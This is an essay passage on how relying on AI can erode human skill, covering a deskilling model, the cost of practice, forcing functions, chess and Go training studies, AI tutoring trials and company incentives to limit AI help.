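In the first equation, people gain skill from the tasks they do themselves and lose it through the tasks they delegate, at a speed set by Δ. The second equation compares the person's error, (1 − θ)², with the AI's. People delegate more when the AI's error is smaller than theirs and less when it is larger, and κ sets how quickly they adjust. They consider only current results, not what delegating does to their future skill.

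Take two people who are exactly as good as the AI, with θ and θₐ both at 0.5 and Δ at 2. One delegates 30% of their tasks and the other 40%. The square bracket in the first equation is then:

- 30% delegated: 0.7 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.05
- 40% delegated: 0.6 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.10

The person who delegates 30% gets slightly better than the AI, so they delegate less, practise more and improve further, eventually approaching full skill and delegating nothing. The person who delegates 40% falls slightly behind the AI, delegates more and ends up with no skill. The tipping point is one task in three. If both had kept delegating at their starting rates, their skill levels would have settled at about 0.54 and 0.43, a much smaller difference. The main result is that small differences at the start can lead to opposite outcomes when people adjust their reliance to how well the AI is doing.

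Better AI makes loss of skill more likely. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the tipping point never rises as the AI improves, and that a good enough AI will cause anyone who delegates some tasks and isn't already perfect to lose their skill. In a variant where people also learn from the AI's output, those who cross the tipping point keep some skill but still end up delegating everything.

The model is deliberately simple, and nobody has fitted it to data on real people. It assumes that anyone who practises without AI eventually becomes perfect, so it predicts that people who start out worse than the AI will gain from delegating at first but later do worse than if they had never had it. If the AI is instead better than any person can become, people who delegate everything will lose their skill but still get better results. The basic model also assumes that people judge the AI's performance accurately.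 Huang and Vishnoi show that overestimating the AI makes people more likely to end up doing worse than they would have without it, and a checker who has stopped noticing the AI's errors will overestimate it.

The Polish doctors couldn't have spiralled in this way, because their centres scheduled when the AI was on. A developer who can open a chatbot at any time is more like the people in the model.

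### When practice pays for itself

Keeping a skill means doing some cases unaided that the AI would have done better. Suppose a radiologist's accuracy without AI has slipped to 70%, 50 unaided cases would bring it back to 80%, and the AI is right 90% of the time. Each practice case then means 0.2 fewer correct answers on average, or ten fewer over all 50. Each later case that the radiologist does alone gains 0.1 correct answers, so the practice produces a net gain only if the radiologist has to do more than 100 later cases unaided. If the AI is available for 98% of cases, reaching 100 unaided cases would take 5,000 cases in total, and the skill might well fade again before then.

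This calculation understates the benefit of practice because it leaves out supervision. Suppose practice also raises the share of the AI's mistakes that the radiologist corrects from 20% to 40%, without leading them to wrongly override more of its correct answers. Each case with the AI then gains 0.02 correct answers. Over 100 cases, 98 with the AI working normally and two without it, the total gain is about 2.2 correct answers, mostly from the 98. The practice therefore breaks even after about 460 cases instead of 5,000.

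The argument for practice is weaker when the AI is more accurate. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the 50 practice cases result in 14.5 fewer correct answers. The radiologist also has fewer AI mistakes to catch later, and so needs about 3,700 cases to break even. Practising on old scans with known diagnoses would take time but wouldn't add misdiagnoses, so it could be worthwhile even with an AI this accurate.

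### Which skills are worth keeping

Some skills are worth losing. Few adults can still do long division quickly, and hardly anyone is worse off for it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' 2023 paper gives the examples of handwriting after the keyboard and changing gears after the automatic gearbox, and points out that maintaining an obsolete skill takes time from learning a useful one. Even the accounting manager whose team had been caught out still thought that the software was highly beneficial, according to Rinta-Kahila (2024), in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*

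Whether a skill is obsolete depends partly on whether people need it to supervise the machine. Someone who uses a calculator needs a rough idea of how big the answer should be, but not the method of long division. Similarly, the accountants didn't need to calculate every figure by hand, but they did need to know which steps a correct tax report requires, because they were legally responsible for the reports and the new system had left out a step. Checking a task can require much less knowledge than doing it, and that knowledge can be easier to maintain.

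People may also need a skill when the machine fails, and the time they have to respond matters. The accountants had months to relearn their work, and a clinic whose AI breaks down can postpone some colonoscopies, but the pilots of Flight 447 had about four minutes. The case for regular manual practice is therefore much stronger for pilots than for accountants, even if their automation is equally reliable.

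Finally, somebody has to train the next generation. A trainee who learns to find adenomas with AI will need a teacher who can point out the ones the AI missed. Not every member of a profession has to keep every skill, as long as enough members keep each one. The Finnish firm tried something like this by making one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching them to the others. But the accountants didn't get much out of training on new tax rules, because they knew the software would apply the changes whether or not they understood them.

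## Kinds of AI help that keep people learning

Designers of AI help can keep people from losing their skills, as the Finnish accountants did, by leaving part of the work to the user. Some designs make people attempt the whole problem before they see any advice. Others point out the hard part or give one step at a time. A few groups have even learned from finished answers.

### Answer first, then consult

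A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that stops people from accepting an answer before they have thought about it. Medicine already used them before they were applied to AI. For example, one rule requires a doctor to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in 2021. In one version, people had to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. In another, they had to wait for the AI's answer, and in a third, they saw it only if they asked. People with these versions followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who got the AI's answer and an explanation straight away.

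Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that the benefits of forcing functions often come with lower usability and satisfaction. This is understandable, because when an AI is right 19 times in 20, working out an answer first can improve the result on at most one question in 20. But someone who is trying to learn may benefit from all 20, because producing an answer helps people remember it. The same feature could therefore be useful in a course even if it is a nuisance at work.

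The 2021 experiment mainly helped people with a high *need for cognition*, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a later experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the AI's influence on them, particularly among those with a low need for cognition. Forcing functions may therefore be least useful to people who need the most prompting to think.

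Chatbots often produce a plan and a long draft, which makes it harder for people to work out their own answer first and then compare it with the AI's. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about the AI's plan instead. The 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

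The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was statistically clear only against the what-if group, not against people who had no questions to answer. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group judged the drafts less accurately than people with no questions. Ghosh and colleagues recommend asking about assumptions, but I think their results are too inconsistent to support this. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although that group accepted the most faulty drafts, so choosing a design by user ratings would again have led to the wrong choice.

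These experiments measured whether people caught the AI's mistakes at the time. They didn't test what anyone could do later without it.

### Questioning and opposition

Advait Sarkar, who also worked on the experiment with AI plans, argues in *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (Communications of the ACM) for an AI "provocateur" that criticises the user's work but doesn't produce any of it. Suppose a council officer writes that closing a street to cars will help its shops, because shops in another city gained customers that way. A provocateur might ask whether the other city's shops sold similar things, and whether they drew their new customers away from shops on nearby streets.

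Sarkar admits that constant criticism would frustrate users, and that designers don't yet know how many challenges to show or how often. Most of his support comes from education. He cites work by Salomon in which software that periodically asked students questions about a text lastingly improved their reading comprehension. Microsoft Research has built prototypes of AI that challenges users. Sarkar, Rintel and colleagues explain in *Rethinking AI in Knowledge Work* that such an AI might help with the draft and also point out tensions between sources or suggest another way to read the data. They describe what they hope the prototypes will do but give no results on whether people reason better after using them.

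Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025) did measure results in an experiment with AI teammates, *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates*. They asked 212 people to rank 12 items salvaged from a plane crash by how useful they would be for survival in a freezing wilderness. Each person ranked the items alone, discussed them for ten minutes in a group of three, and then ranked them alone again. In 64 of the 92 groups, the third member was secretly GPT-5, instructed to be either supportive or contrarian.

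In groups with a supportive AI, people more often asked for one another's ideas and combined them. In groups with a contrarian AI, people disagreed more and gave reasons for their claims more often. But livelier discussion did not always come with more learning. People who more often applied a sound principle to the situation ended up with better rankings, while those who more often backed up their claims did not.

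Individual rankings also improved. Yan and colleagues scored each one by its total distance from an expert's ranking, so lower scores are better. Final scores averaged 43.2 in all-human groups, 37.3 in groups with a supportive AI and 32.5 in groups with a contrarian one. After adjustment for people's first rankings and how they took part in the discussion, the contrarian AI's advantage over all-human groups was clear, while the supportive AI's was borderline (*p* = 0.06).

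I doubt that disagreement alone explains this. A random order would score about 48 on average, and participants started at about 46, so they knew almost nothing about the subject. GPT-5 probably had much more information about it, and people may have picked up facts from it. That doesn't explain why the contrarian AI helped more than the supportive one, since both were the same model. One possible reason is that opposing a proposal requires explaining what is wrong with it, which passes on information, whereas a supportive AI can go along with a bad idea. The second test used the same 12 items a few minutes later, so it showed that people had adopted a better ranking, but not whether they would do better in a real desert crash.

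### Pointing to the decision without making it

A chess program can alert a player that the next move is critical without revealing what to play. Stefanos Poulidis and colleagues call this an *attention signal*, and they call a message that gives the best move an *action signal*. Their INSEAD Knowledge article *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment in which about 300 players from 55 countries played some games with each kind of signal and some with neither.

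Action signals improved the immediate move most, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. One player wrote, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Attention signals helped less at the critical moment, but they also improved the moves that followed. Both kinds of signal led to better play than no help.

Besides laziness, mistakes after an action signal may come from not understanding the move. A player who finds a strong move usually has a plan for what comes next, but a player who is told the move may have no idea why it works. Poulidis and colleagues call this the "uncharted waters" effect. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone. Novices got less from these bare alerts, which don't help much if a player can't see what makes the position critical.

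These were effects within a single game. To study learning, Poulidis worked with Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, two of the researchers behind the Turkish school trial, on a 12-week training programme for more than 200 chess students. Everyone had lessons with a coach and practised on the same app. According to the project's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the app alerted students when a position contained an important opportunity and let them move. It then confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them what they had missed and why. A randomly chosen half of the students also had a button that revealed the best move at any time.

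In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis reports that students with a button for AI help improved by 30%, while students without it improved by 64%. The harm came from asking for help on problems that were hard but within the student's reach. Asking about trivial or far too difficult problems made little difference. More motivated students lost less, but stronger players did not.

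The students with the button also played 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to games played, this would have cut the 64% improvement to about 49%, so less practice could explain a little under half of the gap. The rest presumably came from learning less from each game.

Every student received the alerts, and no group trained without AI. The trial is therefore good evidence against adding the button, but it doesn't show how much of the 64% came from the alerts rather than from the coaching, the feedback and 12 weeks of chess.

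### Hints and tutoring

A tutor reveals more than an alert does, but ideally only enough for the learner to take the next step. The guided tutor in the Turkish school trial worked this way and avoided the harm the open chatbot did, though it didn't raise exam marks. Other tutoring trials have found gains, and the size of each gain depends partly on what the comparison group was doing.

The best-known study is a trial by Kestin and colleagues, published in 2025, with fewer than 200 Harvard students in an introductory physics course. The comparison group had a good class, in which students worked on problems together and the lecturer gave feedback before explaining. The other students stayed in their rooms and did the same activities with an AI tutor. The next week, the groups swapped. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports that the tutor had the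 correct solutions and instructions to keep its messages short, reveal one step at a time, and encourage students to try each problem first.

Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. But the trial covered only two lessons and tested students right at the end of each session. Supervisors also watched the students over Zoom, so the trial doesn't show that students would use the tutor properly by themselves. Kestin thinks the tutor is best for introducing a topic before class. When he tried it for homework, it seemed to help with basic problems but not with advanced ones.

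In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested 13 AI tutors that had little special design, using questions like those in the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. Each student took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test alone. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a trial of an AI tutor called Medly with pupils preparing for GCSE exams in physics, chemistry and biology.

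*Tutor CoPilot* (2024) describes a system that gives human tutors suggestions during a lesson. The tutor decides what to say, so the pupil can't ask the AI for the answer. Tutors with the system more often used strategies that build understanding, although some complained that its language didn't suit the pupils' age.

| | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Kestin and colleagues** | A class based on active learning | More than twice the gain, on a test in the same session |
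| **Northcutt and colleagues** | Unrelated videos | About 6 points more out of 100, on a test in the same session |
| **Northcutt and colleagues** | Human tutors | About the same gain |
| ***Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*** | Usual revision | 14.0 marks against 11.4 |
| ***Tutor CoPilot*** | Human tutors without the AI | Pupils 4 points more likely to master the topic, and up to 9 points with lower-rated tutors |

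Watching unrelated videos is a very weak alternative, so the second row shows that an hour of AI tutoring is better than no teaching, but not whether it is better than an hour with a textbook. The comparison with human tutors is more impressive, given that the cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 cents per session and a human tutor about $75. The researchers established equivalence for the mathematics questions and for both sections combined, but not for the verbal questions alone. In the GCSE trial, 31% of pupils never took the final test, and more of them were in the comparison group, which could have biased the result in either direction.

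None of this shows that learners remember what they were taught. Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested retention directly, using an ordinary chatbot, in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Some could use AI as well as the web and other sources, while the rest could use everything except AI. All of them then took a test, and about a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, all without help.

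Students who had been allowed AI scored 63.5% on the first test, versus 56.3% for the others. A week later they scored 53.9%, versus 50.0%, and graders also rated their unassisted essays higher. The first gap is only about a third of a question on a five-question test, and the second is smaller. But both are in the opposite direction from the Turkish result, and this chatbot had no instructions to hold back answers.

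The task may explain much of the difference. In Turkey, students could ask for the answer and be finished. Contractor and Reyes's students had to learn enough to pass a test that affected their pay, and they most often asked the AI to explain a concept. Those with AI spent a slightly smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. They also enjoyed the work more, so help that supports learning needn't be unpleasant.

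Students who mostly had the AI write for them handed in better essays on the day, but had lost that advantage a week later. This fits what happened to the people who asked for answers in Liu and colleagues' fractions trial. However, only about seven students, or 9% of those who used AI, had it do most of the writing.

### Learning from a stronger player

Go professionals have spent years studying finished answers from programs that play far better than they do, and they seem to have improved. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Shin and colleagues later used a strong Go program to judge 5.8 million professional moves made since 1950. In a 2023 paper they reported that the quality of human moves rose markedly after such programs appeared, and that players more often tried moves nobody had played before.

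Some of this could be memorised openings, especially as the researchers judged the moves with the same kind of program the players had been studying. A professional can also use a Go program in a way that a pupil with a chatbot usually doesn't. After a game, the player can go back to the move where the program's estimate of their chances dropped, try the move they had wanted to play, and see the program's strongest reply. The program doesn't explain its moves in words, so the player has to work out the reasons and then play the next tournament without it.

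Schut and colleagues (2025) went further and tried to teach people ideas taken from inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. They searched its internal workings for patterns that guided its play, and kept those that a weaker program could learn from examples and that weren't typical of human games. Four grandmasters then tried positions that depended on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar positions, and tried new ones. All four did better on the new positions. With four players and no comparison group, some of the improvement may have come from practice, but the study suggests that people can learn from a system that can't explain its moves.

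People don't have to be experts to learn this way, since the customer support agents kept some of their gains when their AI went down. Expertise may still help, because experts know enough to see why an answer is good. Contractor and Reyes mention that Autor and colleagues found an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied those agents in *Generative AI at Work*. The AI suggested replies during live customer chats, which agents could send, change or ignore. Agents with the AI resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained most, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. Tsipursky adds that less experienced agents seemed to pick up ways of communicating that stronger agents already used. The evidence that agents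 had learned comes from outages, which the company didn't assign at random, so it is only suggestive.

The agents weren't experts, but they could see from the customer's next message whether a suggestion had worked. They were already trying to solve the problem when the suggestion arrived, and similar problems came up many times a week.

Go players and grandmasters had similar opportunities, because they could compare the AI's answer with their own attempt and test it on the board. Expertise probably matters most when feedback is poor. A junior lawyer may not find out for months whether a clause the AI drafted was any good, whereas a senior lawyer can judge it immediately.

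### Is it the partnership, or the effort and feedback?

The partner model would explain some of these results. Kestin's tutor responded to what each student had tried, and Contractor and Reyes's students did best in the long run when they worked with the AI instead of having it write the essay. But the chess app did well without any conversation, and neither it nor a Go program responds to a user's reasons for a move. By the definitions used here, the chess app's alerts are closer to a tool, and the Go program is an oracle whose answers its users don't accept on trust.

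In the successful cases, people made an attempt and then found out how good it was. I think this explains more of the results than partnership does. It also explains why a conversation can fail, since a student can chat with an AI for an hour, agree with everything it writes and never attempt a problem.

A partner should still have an advantage when learners can't make sense of the feedback. A strong player who is shown a better move can usually see the idea behind it, but a pupil who adds 2/3 and 1/4, gets 3/7 and is told only that it is wrong may try 3/12 next. She needs someone to notice that she added the denominators. Collins and colleagues' first condition for partnership is that the AI understands the user in this way. Novices' need for such understanding would explain why they got less from attention signals.

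A fair test would give two groups the same problems, have everyone answer before seeing the correct solution, and then let only one group discuss its mistakes with the AI. Any difference on a later test would be due to the conversation. None of the trials above did this. Kestin's trial compared a tutor with a class, and the 12-week chess trial compared two versions of an app, neither of which included conversation.

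Conversing with an AI may also take more mental effort unrelated to the task than reading a short alert does. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a review of four surgical training studies with 268 participants in total, found slightly better surgical technique after AI tutoring than after expert teaching, with low certainty. However, the trainees with AI reported more mental effort that was unrelated to the surgery.

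### Would companies build it?

Liu and colleagues describe current AI systems as "fundamentally short-sighted collaborators", unlike a mentor, who puts a person's growth ahead of quick results. Companies have a reason to keep them that way, because most people who ask a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet want a working spreadsheet, and if one chatbot makes them guess the formula first, they can easily switch to another. Companies that rely on user ratings would also tend to drop forcing functions, since people rated the most effective ones worst.

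The chess trial suggests that the incentives differ when people are paying to learn. Many students with the button reported that using it made training less rewarding, and they practised less. A company that sells chess courses would therefore have a commercial reason to leave the button out. Schools and employers could have similar reasons to buy AI tools that limit their help, because they pay for what people can do afterwards. But pupils could still get unrestricted help from a chatbot on their phones.

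Companies have started to let users choose how AI helps them. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that asks questions and gives hints, and students could turn the mode off at any time. Offering a choice respects adults who know what they want, but it has the same weakness as the button. The chess students knew they were relying on the button too much, yet they still went from about five requests per game in the first week to 11 in the last.

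Letting learners set the limit in advance, when they aren't stuck, might work better. A student could set the chatbot on Sunday to give only hints until Friday's test, with no way to undo the setting before then. The company would lose little, since the student could still use the chatbot for other tasks, such as fixing a spreadsheet.
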